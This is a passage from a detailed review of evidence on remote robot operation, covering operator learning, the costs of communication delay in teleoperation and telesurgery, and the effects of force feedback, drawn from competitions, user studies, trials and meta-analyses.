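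*Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) reports that four teams completed the course, on six of the 28 runs. The winner was NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, whose judge finished in 5 minutes 50 seconds, including about a minute and a half spent hearing and repeating the instructions. The other three teams' best times were 10:50, 21:09 and 24:47.

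The judges were new to the robots they drove, but XPRIZE had chosen them because they had operated the most systems in the semifinals. They also had to declare that they were not prone to sickness in virtual reality. The final is therefore better evidence of how fast an experienced operator can switch to a new robot than of what a complete beginner can do.

Teams had also known the tasks for about five months, and they rehearsed training the judges as well as operating the robot. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a training schedule that the team had practised on outsiders in its laboratory. The team spent about a quarter of an hour explaining the system, filming the judge's face for an animated display and strapping the judge in. For most of the remaining time, the judge practised with copies of the competition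 objects. For the drill and the stones, the team told the judge the technique its experts had worked out.

NimbRo's first judge had taken 8:15 the day before. The team then raised the robot's top speed and told the second judge to take more risks, so the faster time isn't evidence of learning.

The number of teams that failed is also weak evidence about the operators, because some robots broke and others lost their wireless connection. One team spent more than 16 of its 25 minutes getting its robot to move.

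The winning system combined a headset with an exoskeleton. The second-place team, Pollen Robotics, used a consumer headset and controllers, plus an elbow device for force feedback. The third-place team, from Northeastern University, used a large screen instead of a headset and projected laser lines to help the judge gauge distance. In the final, teams with headsets did not do measurably better than teams with screens.

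Teams with force feedback in the arms completed about three more tasks than those without, but they also got higher ratings for picture and sound, which force feedback cannot have improved. Hauser and colleagues suspect having force feedback was partly a sign of a well-prepared team.

### How quickly beginners improve

After the competition, Lenz and colleagues had 35 people operate the NimbRo robot on a shorter course. Participants drove around a barrier to a switch, then found the heavier of two bottles and placed it in a ring. They also unscrewed a bolt with the drill. Everyone first watched a short video about the system, and one group also trained on the course for ten minutes.

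| Group | People | Average time | Runs in which the team had to replace a dropped bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 18 | 5 min 11 s | 7 |
| Video and 10 minutes' training | 14 | 2 min 22 s | 2 |
| Experts from the team | 3 | 1 min 10 s | 0 |

Everyone finished within 12 minutes without help. The ten minutes of training closed about 70% of the gap between the beginners and the experts, but the trained group still took twice as long as the experts, who had many hours of practice. Part of the gain must have come from knowing the course, since the group trained on it.

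Early learning is similarly fast with copy arms. For *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, researchers recruited eight computer science students. Half had never operated a robot remotely, and none had used this one. They had three minutes of free practice, watched an expert do each task and then did it five times. Their average time fell from 46 seconds to 28 for wiping up spilled wine, and from 75 to 36 for using a cabinet. By the fifth trial, the average participant was approaching the expert's speed.

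That took only about ten minutes at the controls, but the test was easy, with five trials of a task someone had just demonstrated. The participants were also all graduate students in computing, aged 21 to 26.

The choice of controls can matter more than experience. *SPOT* (2026) tested three interfaces for controlling a humanoid on three experienced participants and seven novices. The table compares the novices using SPOT's own interface, which was the best of the three, with the experienced participants using one of the other two.

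| Task | Novices, SPOT interface | Experienced, rival interface |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with an unexpected drop | 21.3 s | 23.9 s |
| Retrieving an object off to one side | 7.7 s | 9.9 s |
| Retrieving an object with both hands | 10.9 s | 13.4 s |
| Using a light switch | 12.6 s | 15.7 s |

The novices were faster on every task. Experience still helped when both groups used the same interface, but three people are too few to estimate how much. The experienced group also included people who knew immersive displays but not necessarily robots.

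Changing the controls of a single robot arm had a similarly large effect. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), 20 operators took a median of 5.4 minutes to do a job with a joystick and 2.5 minutes to do the same job with a touchscreen.

### Operators against bare hands

Expert performance is a weak standard if even experts are slow. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared operating a robot remotely with using bare hands on ten household tasks, each repeated 40 times with each method. The three people who did the bare-hand and headset trials had more than three months' experience operating robots. The table gives average times for five of the tasks and total successes for all ten.

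| Task | Bare hands | Copy arm with force feedback | Copy arm without | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 s | 198 s | 179 s | 234 s |
| Uncap a pen and put it on paper | 7 s | 36 s | 42 s | 52 s |
| Pour water | 12 s | 87 s | 93 s | 104 s |
| Pass a cup between hands | 8 s | 77 s | 89 s | 98 s |
| Scoop rice | 11 s | 48 s | 52 s | 74 s |
| Successes in 400 trials, all tasks | 397 | 360 | 328 | 309 |

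Across the ten tasks, operators typically took seven or eight times as long with the ordinary copy arm as with their bare hands, and nearly ten times as long with the headset. These ratios exclude failed attempts, which makes the robot look better than it was. Some of the bare-hand times are also oddly long, including 19 seconds to pick up a spoon, so the true gap in speed could be even wider.

Zhou and colleagues also built a copy arm that stiffened when the operator seemed about to make a mistake. Operators then succeeded in 394 of 400 trials, nearly as often as with bare hands, but were still about six times slower. Software can apparently prevent most failures without bringing operators close to the speed of someone working by hand.

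More practice might narrow the gap. The participants in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* were still improving with the robot when the study ended, although the nine surgeons and residents among them had already levelled off by hand. A comparison made that early is between expert manual skill and beginner robot control. Zhou and colleagues' operators had months of experience and were no longer beginners, though they may have been with the particular equipment they used.

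Remote work is not always much slower than direct work. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 volunteers scanned blood vessels directly, through a robot, and by guiding another person's hand from a distance. Scans took an average of 196 seconds directly and 229 through another person, and the robot's times did not differ measurably from the guided person's. Ultrasound suits remote operation unusually well because the operator moves one probe over one surface and works from an image on a screen even when in the room.

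### Paid operators and home robots

People were paid to operate home robots remotely before the robots could do housework by themselves. *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* (Olson, 2023) describes about six people in Dumaguete, in the Philippines, who worked in shifts driving robots in London for a start-up called Prosper Robotics. The company had hired mostly gamers. They wore consumer headsets, sometimes for several hours at a time, and one man's eyes watered after his first session. In one customer's flat, a robot mopped the floor, wiped surfaces and loaded the dishwasher, including the detergent pods.

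Teleoperation has since grown into an industry, partly because companies train policies on recordings of it. Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, writes that companies recruit mainly in lower-wage countries and that start-ups in China, India, Europe and the United States sell the recordings. He argues that operators move slowly and overcorrect because they cannot feel objects or judge depth reliably. Rudin runs a company that sells a rival training method, but the slowness he describes matches Zhou and colleagues' measurements.

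Neither Olson nor Rudin says how long operators train before they start work or how many tasks they complete in an hour. A forecaster would want these figures most, because paid operators may spend hundreds of hours on one robot, far more than anyone in the user studies did.

The best-known home robot is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, which began taking orders at $20,000 in October 2025. According to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, operators controlled the robot in large parts of the launch videos, and some viewers felt betrayed. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried NEO under remote control, loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. That is a slow pace of about 100 seconds an item, close to the 98 seconds Zhou and colleagues' headset operators took to pass a cup from one robot arm to the other and put it down.

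Customers who want NEO to do something it has not learned can turn on Expert Mode, in which a remote 1X employee takes over and records the task for training. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, reports that an operator in a headset still controlled the robot a year after the launch. Some of the home deployments that companies have announced for the end of 2026 will probably rely heavily on operators, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). 1X has excluded families with young children from its home testing.

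Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024, almost certainly with people controlling them. Understanding AI points out that the robots' hardware was good enough for bartending, but their software was not.

### The hand, the view or the controls?

Skilled operators fail at some tasks because of the robot's hand. More XPRIZE runs ended at the drill task than at any other. The operator had to hold a heavy tool, line it up with a bolt and press its trigger, which Hauser and colleagues consider almost impossible with a simple two-jawed gripper. Three-fingered hands were enough for the second- and third-placed teams, which both finished.

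Robot hands are improving quickly. In 2025, NEO could handle only large objects such as a vacuum cleaner, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026). The hand that 1X presented in July 2026 has 25 degrees of freedom including the wrist, compared with the 27 usually credited to a human hand. *Neo robot hands breakthrough can build LEGOs, unzip jackets* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that it can also open a bag of snacks. These are the company's demonstrations, so they show that the hand can do these tasks but not how often it succeeds. A more capable hand is also harder to map to the operator's controls, because someone holding a controller with a trigger cannot move that many joints separately.

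The rest of the robot's body limits how long an operator can work. Understanding AI describes a 2025 system that made a humanoid copy its operator's whole-body movements. The motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, and the robot shut down and collapsed if run for too long. Operators of the G1, a widely used humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, now get 5 to 15 minutes of work before a ten-minute rest. Balance is also a problem. Both robots that relied on legs to get around at the XPRIZE final fell over, one after hitting a pillar.

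A poor view causes many of the remaining errors. XPRIZE judges blamed narrow or delayed pictures for collisions and fumbled objects, and a black drill trigger was hard to see against a black background. Lenz and colleagues tested the effect of the view by restricting the movement of their robot's head. People took an average of 71 seconds on a task when the head copied all their head movements, 112 seconds when it could only turn and tilt, and 158 seconds when it stayed still. The arms and hands were the same throughout, but times varied widely and there were only seven attempts with each version.

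Slow or indirect controls prevent quick movements. In *DexDirect* (2026), people using AnyTeleop, a system that tracks the operator's hand by camera, never managed to type on a keyboard within the time allowed because the robot responded too late for a brief press and release. They also failed to wipe a whiteboard because they could not judge how far the hand was from the board. With copy arms, Yao and colleagues could not throw a ball from one robot arm to the other and catch it.

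Both teams also had people stand beside the robot and move its arms directly. Comparing this with teleoperation helps to show whether the robot or the remote link is the obstacle. In the same time, DexDirect's participants completed 481 demonstrations by guiding the arm, compared with 151 through another remote system and 28 through AnyTeleop. In Yao and colleagues' study, seven people with little or no teleoperation experience inserted a battery into a remote control ten times with each method. They were up to three times as fast guiding the arms as using copy arms.

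Guiding restores direct sight and touch and removes the delay together, so these experiments cannot show which matters most. The person's muscles also help move the arm, which could hide weak motors. But after training on guided demonstrations, Yao and colleagues' robot repeated the movements under its own power. It inserted the battery in 5.7 seconds, compared with 17.9 seconds for a robot trained on copy-arm demonstrations. It also folded a pair of shorts in 5.9 seconds and caught the ball in 80% of attempts.

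The copy-arm tests used a different robot model, so part of that threefold difference may come from the arms. Even so, grippers no more dexterous than those in many remote-operation studies worked at close to human speed when the person teaching them could see and feel the task directly. An operator using a headset or copy arm can therefore be much slower than the robot's body allows.

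## Operating through a time delay

Delay in the link between operator and robot can slow the work even when the robot, the controls and the view are good. A surgeon at a da Vinci console sees the camera's picture almost at once. An operator controlling a robot across a continent may wait a fifth of a second to see what a command did, and one controlling a robot on the Moon from Earth would wait several seconds.

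### Move and wait

William Ferrell studied long delays at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Thomas Sheridan, and wrote a doctoral thesis on them, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964). The people in Ferrell's experiments did simple but precise tasks with a basic manipulator. They did not try to steer it continuously. They made a move, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next move. Ferrell and Sheridan wrote in IEEE Spectrum (1967) that this strategy is accurate and reliable, but that completion time rises roughly in a straight line with the delay:

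T = T_0 + N × L

T_0 is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of moves that end in a wait, and L is the round-trip delay. With 12 moves and a delay of 3 seconds, waiting adds 36 seconds, so a 20-second job takes 56 seconds. Ferrell and Sheridan put the delay at about 2.6 seconds for a manipulator on the Moon and at least 188 seconds for one on Mars. With the same 12 moves, waiting would add 31 seconds on the Moon and almost 38 minutes on Mars.

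Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a more capable arm, which had six degrees of freedom and copied the operator's arm and hand. Black delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds. Three students who had never used a remote manipulator stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Nobody told them how to cope with the delay, but all three chose to move and wait. Each wait lasted slightly more than 3.5 seconds.

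The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it, and the final positioning was affected most. When Black made the hole in the plate smaller, positioning took significantly longer with the delay, but not without it. The students judged depth from a flat television picture. Without the delay, they could move an object back and forth until it looked right, but that was impossible when they had to wait 3.5 seconds to see the result of each movement. Their hands also drifted while they waited, and even breathing could move the control.

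### Why continuous control fails

A simple tracking model explains why people stop steering continuously. Suppose an operator follows a wandering target by moving the machine towards it at a speed proportional to the gap they see:

v(t) = ω × e(t − τ)

Here v is the machine's speed, e is the gap and τ is the total delay, including the operator's own reaction time. The constant ω, in radians per second, describes how strongly the operator corrects and roughly sets the fastest back-and-forth movement they can follow.

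Because of the delay, the operator corrects a gap that has since changed. In a back-and-forth movement, the machine's position already lags a quarter of a cycle (90°) behind the correction, since it takes time to get anywhere. The delay adds a further lag of ωτ radians. If the two add up to half a cycle (180°), each correction pushes the machine the way it is already swinging, and the swings grow. Engineers therefore keep a safety margin, often 45°, which leaves 45° (π/4 radians) for the delay:

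ω = (π/4) / τ ≈ 0.785 / τ

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put a pilot's own delay at 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. If the operator adds 0.2 seconds and the equipment adds 0.1, the total delay is 0.3 seconds and ω can be about 2.6 radians per second. A link that adds half a second raises the total to 0.8 seconds and reduces ω to 1.0. The fastest swing the operator can follow safely then lasts 6.4 seconds instead of 2.4. With Black's delay it would last about half a minute, so it makes sense that the students preferred to stop and wait.

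The model describes people who respond only to the error they currently see. Someone who can see the path ahead can plan for it, so the formula shows how quickly delay worsens fine correction but does not predict how long a whole task will take.

### How much delay is too much?

Surgical researchers have looked for the longest delay a surgeon can tolerate. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes a study in which 16 medical students did two exercises on a surgical simulator with delays of up to a second, then rated the difficulty and their own safety, precision and fluency. The researchers concluded that delays under 200 milliseconds were ideal and 300 was suitable. They thought 400 to 500 might be acceptable, and 600 to 700 only for simple, low-risk procedures. At 800 or more, surgery became quite difficult.

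Other studies put the limit lower. Pilot work for *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* suggested that surgeons stop tolerating delay somewhere between 100 and 200 milliseconds. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight senior surgeons and eight trainees operated on pigs with added delays of up to 200 milliseconds. The senior surgeons tended to give lower ratings at delays of 150 milliseconds or more, while the trainees' ratings did not change markedly. Experts may notice shorter delays because they know how the robot should feel.

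*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a mobile robot first showed a significant loss of both speed and accuracy at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers interpret the lower speed as drivers deliberately slowing down to keep control. The delay at which a loss first becomes significant depends partly on the number of participants, since a small study can miss a small loss at a shorter delay.

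Measured times suggest that performance declines gradually as delay increases. In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, a remote suturing task took 343 seconds with a delay of 5 milliseconds, 405 seconds with 300, 517 with 600 and 707 with 900. Each increase in delay added more time than the last. The tracking model also predicts a gradual decline, so a figure such as 200 milliseconds is better understood as a judgement about how much loss is acceptable than as a limit of human ability.

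Results also depend on the instructions participants receive. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials, they began to alternate between moving and pausing, so the researchers imposed a pace and a time limit to prevent this. These constraints isolate the effect of delay on continuous movement, but they also prevent operators from using the strategy that keeps them accurate.

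### Surgery over long distances

In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* calls the operation a landmark, but one operation could not show whether remote surgery (telesurgery) was as reliable as ordinary surgery.

In later operations, distance accounted for little of the delay. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists a series of 29 kidney operations at a typical distance of 187 kilometres, with a total delay of 176 milliseconds. In a series of six operations between Beijing and Sanya, 3,000 kilometres apart, the total was 171 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to Sanya takes only about 30 milliseconds. Most of the rest must come from equipment, such as the devices that compress and restore the video. These devices account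 for 50 of the 70 milliseconds that *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* treats as typical for a domestic operation.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from a randomised trial at five Chinese hospitals, reported in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 72 patients with prostate or kidney tumours to either a surgeon on site or one operating from 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. Nine patients withdrew, mostly because they did not trust the Chinese-made robot or the remote technology.

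| | Remote | On site |
|---|---|---|
| Patients operated on | 32 | 31 |
| Successful operations | 32 | 30 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | 1 patient | 5 patients |
| Surgeon's workload score (lower is easier) | 29 | 48 |

The one failure on site was a crushed cable, which postponed the operation. The difference in operating time could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out remote operations taking up to half an hour longer. The workload scores are hard to believe, because a delay should not make surgery easier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing which method they were using may have biased the surgeons' ratings.

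The average network delay was between 20 and 48 milliseconds, depending on the route, not counting the time needed to process video and move the robot. The Beijing–Sanya series used the same model of robot, so the total delay in the trial was probably well over 100 milliseconds. That would be close to the range in which surgeons begin to complain but below the delays that clearly slow them down. Each surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and a colleague at a second console beside the patient could take over at once. The trial therefore shows that experts can operate safely over a good link, but it provides no evidence about beginners or poor links.

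Surgeons have since attempted harder cases and longer distances. Xinhua (2026) describes an operation in early 2026 in which surgeons in Beijing operated on the liver of a patient about 3,000 kilometres away in Urumqi, whose organs were a mirror image of the usual arrangement. The same team first operated on a patient over a satellite link in 2024. According to China Science Daily (2026), surgeons from countries including India, Greece and Spain carried out intercontinental operations from a congress in Wuhan in November 2026. In the United States, a surgeon working from a hospital 35 miles away removed a patient's prostate in October 2026 as part of a study. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) notes that the study does not establish the system's safety or effectiveness.

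None of these three reports gives the length of the delay, so they add little to what the trial showed about its effects. *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* (Asif, Javaid and colleagues, 2026) asks whether clinical claims about delay have become too optimistic.

### Does practice remove the cost?

Practice can shorten the time a task takes without delay (T_0) and reduce the number of waits (N), but it cannot change the delay itself (L). An operator who learns to do a 12-move task in 8 moves cuts the waiting time from 36 seconds to 24.

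Black's students followed this pattern. They overshot in every direction at first, then less with experience. Black judged that they had reached a plateau after four and a half hours of practice over three days, but they still took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Three students practicing for a few hours is weak evidence that they had stopped improving, and with more practice they might have needed fewer moves. But even a perfect operator would have to wait whenever the next move depended on seeing the result of the last.

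With shorter delays, people can learn to allow for the lag. *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) notes that this depends on whether operators can predict the outcome of their actions, and on how long and how variable the delay is. A vehicle moving at two metres per second through a constant half-second delay is one metre ahead of where it appears on screen, and a driver can learn to add that metre. If the delay varies between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, the vehicle is anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4 metres ahead. The driver can still learn to add the average distance, but can't tell how far off it will be on a particular turn.

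Remote surgeons who use dedicated lines have the advantage of a nearly constant delay. Three of the four routes in Wang and colleagues' trial used dedicated lines, and the network delay on those three had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 milliseconds. Skill learned over such a line may not carry over to a public network with a similar average delay but more variation.

Extra cues may help people adjust to a delay faster. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023) tested immediate haptic feedback, which operators felt before the delayed picture arrived, and reported better performance and faster adaptation. The feedback changes how people perceive the delay, but they still see the real result late.

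### Predictive displays, local autonomy and motion scaling

A predictive display shows operators where the robot should be now. *Review of Teleoperator Research* describes the basic version, in which the operator's commands go both to the real arm and to a computer model of it. The computer draws the model's current position as a line figure alongside the delayed video. The operator can steer the figure without waiting, and the real arm follows.

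The benefit of predictive displays varies widely. In a 1984 study by Noyes and Sheridan, one cut the time for simple manipulation tasks by more than 70%. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites a study of 57 people in which a simple version improved performance by 20%. The suturing experiment tested a digital twin, a more elaborate model of the robot and its surroundings. The table shows how much time the delay added, compared with suturing at a 5-millisecond delay without the twin.

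| Delay | Time added, without twin | Time added, with twin | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 61 s | 45 s | 27% |
| 600 ms | 174 s | 140 s | 20% |
| 900 ms | 364 s | 295 s | 19% |

The twin saved more seconds at longer delays, but most of the slowdown remained. One likely reason is that software can predict a robot arm, which moves as commanded, much better than it can predict thread and soft tissue. Predictive displays should therefore help most with movement through free space and least at the moment of contact.

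A robot can also compensate for the delay by predicting what its operator is about to do. In *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021), the robot's software starts the predicted movement before the command arrives, so that the returning video matches the operator's current posture. It cannot compensate for the delay at the start of a movement, when it has received too few commands to predict from.

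With local autonomy, the operator has to wait less often. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the operator sets short-term goals and a computer at the remote site carries them out using its own sensors. If the computer can handle "pick up the block" and "put it in the hole", the 12-move task needs two commands, and the total wait falls from 36 seconds to 6.

Operators take time to get the full benefit of automatic routines. Ferrell and Sheridan describe an experiment by McCandlish in which people with many hours of practice on a simulated manipulator could hand parts of the task to such routines. At first this did not reduce the total number of commands, because they became less careful with the parts they still did themselves, but the total eventually fell. When a routine was unreliable, operators often called up the display to check on it. On a real link with a time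 delay, these checks would bring back some of the waiting.

Motion scaling, which shrinks the surgeon's movements on the da Vinci, also limits how far a robot moves before its operator sees the result. If a surgeon's hand moves at five centimetres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the instrument travels 1.5 centimetres without scaling before the surgeon sees it move. Five-to-one scaling reduces that distance to three millimetres. In the tracking model, scaling has the same effect as a weaker correction, so it makes control steadier but not faster.

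### Human skill or the communication link?

Testing the same operator on the same robot with and without the delay best separates the operator's skill from the effects of the link. Black did this with students, who took roughly ten times as long with the delay. The difference reflects both the link and the poor depth cues, which the delay prevented the students from working around. Their times without the delay are the better measure of skill.

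By that standard, delay has almost no effect on the learning curves of surgeons at an ordinary console, which reflect the surgeons and their equipment. The same is broadly true for operators who control humanoids over local Wi-Fi, although even that short delay can slow fine corrections. But the speed of the workers in the Philippines who drove home robots in London depended on distance as well as ability. The two places are about 11,000 kilometres apart, so the signal alone needed at least 0.11 seconds for the round trip, before any video processing.

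Slow or failed work over a delayed link is therefore weak evidence for forecasts of AI. An AI running on the robot would not need the link, although large AI models can respond slowly enough to add their own delay. The limit of 0.785/τ applies to any controller that corrects in this way, whether the delay comes from a satellite, a nervous system or a computer.

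## Operating with and without a sense of touch

Many remotely operated machines give their operators no force feedback. One reason is that delayed force feedback can make the controls shake in the operator's hands, whereas delayed video slows the operator down. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) gives cost, space and maintenance as other reasons.

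### What touch supplies

When someone picks up a cup, their fingers usually hide the points of contact from view. They know when to stop closing the hand and start lifting because they can feel the contact. Fingers also have nerve endings that respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slide, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. This early warning lets people grip only as firmly as they need to, which protects fragile things and saves effort.

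Touch also works where people can't see. A mechanic can find a nut behind a pipe by feel, and a surgeon can find a hard lump inside an organ by pressing on it (palpation).

Some information about touch comes from the skin, and some comes from sensors in the muscles and tendons, which register stretch and tension. Force feedback mainly stimulates the muscle and tendon sensors, because the controls push against the whole hand. To imitate sensations from the skin, engineers use small devices that press or vibrate against the fingertips.

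### Linking two arms

In the most common design, according to Bergholz and colleagues, the operator's controls mirror the resistance the robot meets. Sensors on the robot can measure this force, and motors in the controls reproduce it.

Another design needs no force sensor. Software acts like a spring between the control arm and the robot's arm, pulling each towards the other's position. If an object stops the robot while the operator keeps pushing, the gap grows and the operator feels more resistance. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a gap of two centimetres produces 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram. The drawback is that the operator also feels the weight and friction of the robot's arm, even when it is touching nothing.

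Delay causes problems in both designs. Suppose the robot presses on a springy surface that resists with one newton per millimetre. The operator's hand moves 10 millimetres in and straight back out at 50 millimetres per second, but the force arrives a tenth of a second late. The operator feels 5 newtons instead of 10 at the deepest point, and 10 instead of 5 halfway out. The operator does 12.5 millijoules of work pushing in, but the controls do 75 millijoules pushing the hand back out, whereas a real spring would return no more than the operator put in.

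For short delays, the force on the hand is approximately:

F(t) = k x(t − τ) ≈ k x(t) − kτ v(t)

Here k is the stiffness of the surface, x is how far the hand has pushed into it, v is the hand's inward speed and τ is the round-trip delay. The last term works like friction in reverse, because it pushes the hand in the direction it is already moving. Unless the ordinary friction in the operator's arm and the mechanism exceeds this push, the controls bounce off the surface harder each time. A steel plate can therefore make the controls shake at a delay that would be harmless with soft tissue.

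Engineers can add artificial friction, which makes the controls sluggish, or return only a fraction of the force. They can also replace the force with a vibration or a coloured bar on the screen, neither of which pushes the hand.

### Judging force by eye

For about two decades, surgeons using da Vinci robots worked with little or no force feedback. Models before the da Vinci 5, which reached American hospitals in 2024, had no sensors to measure force directly, according to *An effectiveness study across baseline and learning-based force estimation methods* (Yang, Acar and colleagues, 2025). Surgeons learned to estimate force from how much tissue stretched or a thread tightened.

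Surgeons became fairly good at operating without a sense of touch. Rahimi, Hardon and colleagues (2023), in *Force-based assessment of tissue handling skills in simulation training for robot-assisted surgery*, found that experts on the da Vinci used less force than novices in almost all trials, and that both groups became gentler with practice. But sight can be an unreliable substitute for touch. James Gossage, a London surgeon, told Macdonald (2026), in *Revealed*, that visual clues can be hard to see when there is bleeding or the surgeon is distracted.

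The da Vinci 5 has instruments with force sensors near their tips. When the surgeon pushes or pulls on tissue, the hand controls push back, at a low, medium or high setting. Surgeons can typically feel forces above about half a newton. They cannot feel texture or how hard the instrument's jaws are squeezing, as Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*.

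Feeling how hard the robot is squeezing can help operators grip much more gently. Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, asked six people to move grains of puffed rice with the Saroa, a Japanese surgical robot. Their average grip force was 2.14 newtons without feedback and 0.63 newtons with it.

### Testing the da Vinci 5

The manufacturer, Intuitive (2025), advertises a reduction in force of up to 43%, regardless of the surgeon's experience. That figure comes from 28 surgeons working on tissue models. Company staff also took part in the two largest studies with published details.

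Servais and colleagues randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little robotic experience to suture with or without force feedback. Those with feedback applied an average of 1.96 newtons, compared with 2.53 for the others, and made half as many errors (0.44 per exercise compared with 0.88). Most of the reduction in errors came from breaking and fraying the thread less often. Overall time did not differ significantly, although the feedback group was faster on four of the seven exercises.

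The feedback group was reported to use 0.57 newtons less force than the other group at the end, but 0.45 newtons of that difference was already present in the first run, when everyone's feedback was off.

*Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons, who had typically done almost 600 da Vinci operations each. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026), which lists no authors from the da Vinci's manufacturer, studied 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert. The table compares the median force in the chest operations with the average force the expert used to hold tissue out of the way in the rectal operations.

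| Feedback setting | Chest operations | Rectal operations |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.79 N | 3.07 N |
| Low | 1.67 N | 2.58 N |
| Medium | 1.45 N | 2.03 N |
| High | 1.32 N | Not used |

Force fell with each higher feedback setting in both studies, but neither assigned the settings at random. The chest surgeons chose their own, so they may have chosen strong feedback for delicate work. The rectal surgeon did the first three operations with feedback off, so some of the later improvement could have come from practice with a new robot. That surgeon avoided the high setting because it pushed back too strongly.

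Nishi and colleagues also found that the peak force on a second instrument fell from 36 newtons with feedback off to 10 with feedback on medium. This result is doubtful because the surgeon used that instrument for about 82 minutes per operation with feedback off but only 25 on medium, and a longer recording is more likely to include a high peak. The peak of 36 newtons is also hard to interpret because Kneuertz and colleagues state that the system does not quantify forces above 6.5 newtons.

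Gentler handling has not yet produced measurable benefits for patients. Macdonald writes that early American results show faster recovery. But *A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback* (Chang, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) compared settings across 68 colon operations and found no significant difference in bowel recovery time or length of hospital stay. Patients went home after an average of 1.4 days, which left little room for improvement.

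Larger comparisons should soon be possible because the technology is spreading. Intuitive (2026) announced European approval of the force-feedback instruments in September, and Gossage performed the first British operation with them the next month.

### Which operators and tasks benefit

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, so they give a broader picture than studies of any one robot. They usually report an effect size called Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If g is 0.83, the average person with feedback does better than about 80% of people without it. The table gives effects from three meta-analyses, where a positive number means people did better with feedback.

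| Meta-analysis | Control of force | Time | Accuracy or task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical tasks, 2014 | 0.82 (average), 1.09 (peak) | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Teleoperation in general, 2015 | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Robotic surgery, 2023 | 0.83 (average), 0.69 (peak) | 0.83 | 1.50 |

The 2014 figures come from Weber and Schneider's *The Effects of Force Feedback on Surgical Task Performance*, which covers 21 studies. The 2015 figures come from Weber and Eichberger's *The Benefits of Haptic Feedback in Telesurgery and other Teleoperation Systems*. The 2023 figures come from Bergholz and colleagues, who combined 56 studies with 768 participants in total.

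All three found that feedback helps people control force, but their results for time differ, probably because the effect depends on the task. Bergholz and colleagues found the greatest time savings in threading catheters through blood vessels (2.07), where the surgeon sees only a poor X-ray or similar image. Grasping also became faster (1.30), but suturing and cutting did not. Feeling the force may give operators the confidence to move faster in some tasks and make them more cautious in others.

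Feedback also raised success rates (0.80), but mostly in palpation experiments, in which people had to identify tissue by feel. The results varied so widely that a new experiment could plausibly find a large benefit or a substantial loss.

The operator's experience matters as much as the task. Bergholz and colleagues divided participants into people without surgical training, novices with up to a year's practice in the procedure, and experts with several years.

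| Experience | Control of force | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No surgical training | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Novices | 0.68 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Experts | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.38 (not significant) |

Experts have apparently learned to judge by sight much of what beginners need touch to judge. Weber and Schneider's finding that feedback helps less when people can see depth is consistent with this. But the evidence does not establish that expertise makes touch redundant. The force analysis included only ten groups of experts, and the margin of error extends to 0.47, a moderate benefit. Experts were also more accurate with feedback, though only two groups provided data.

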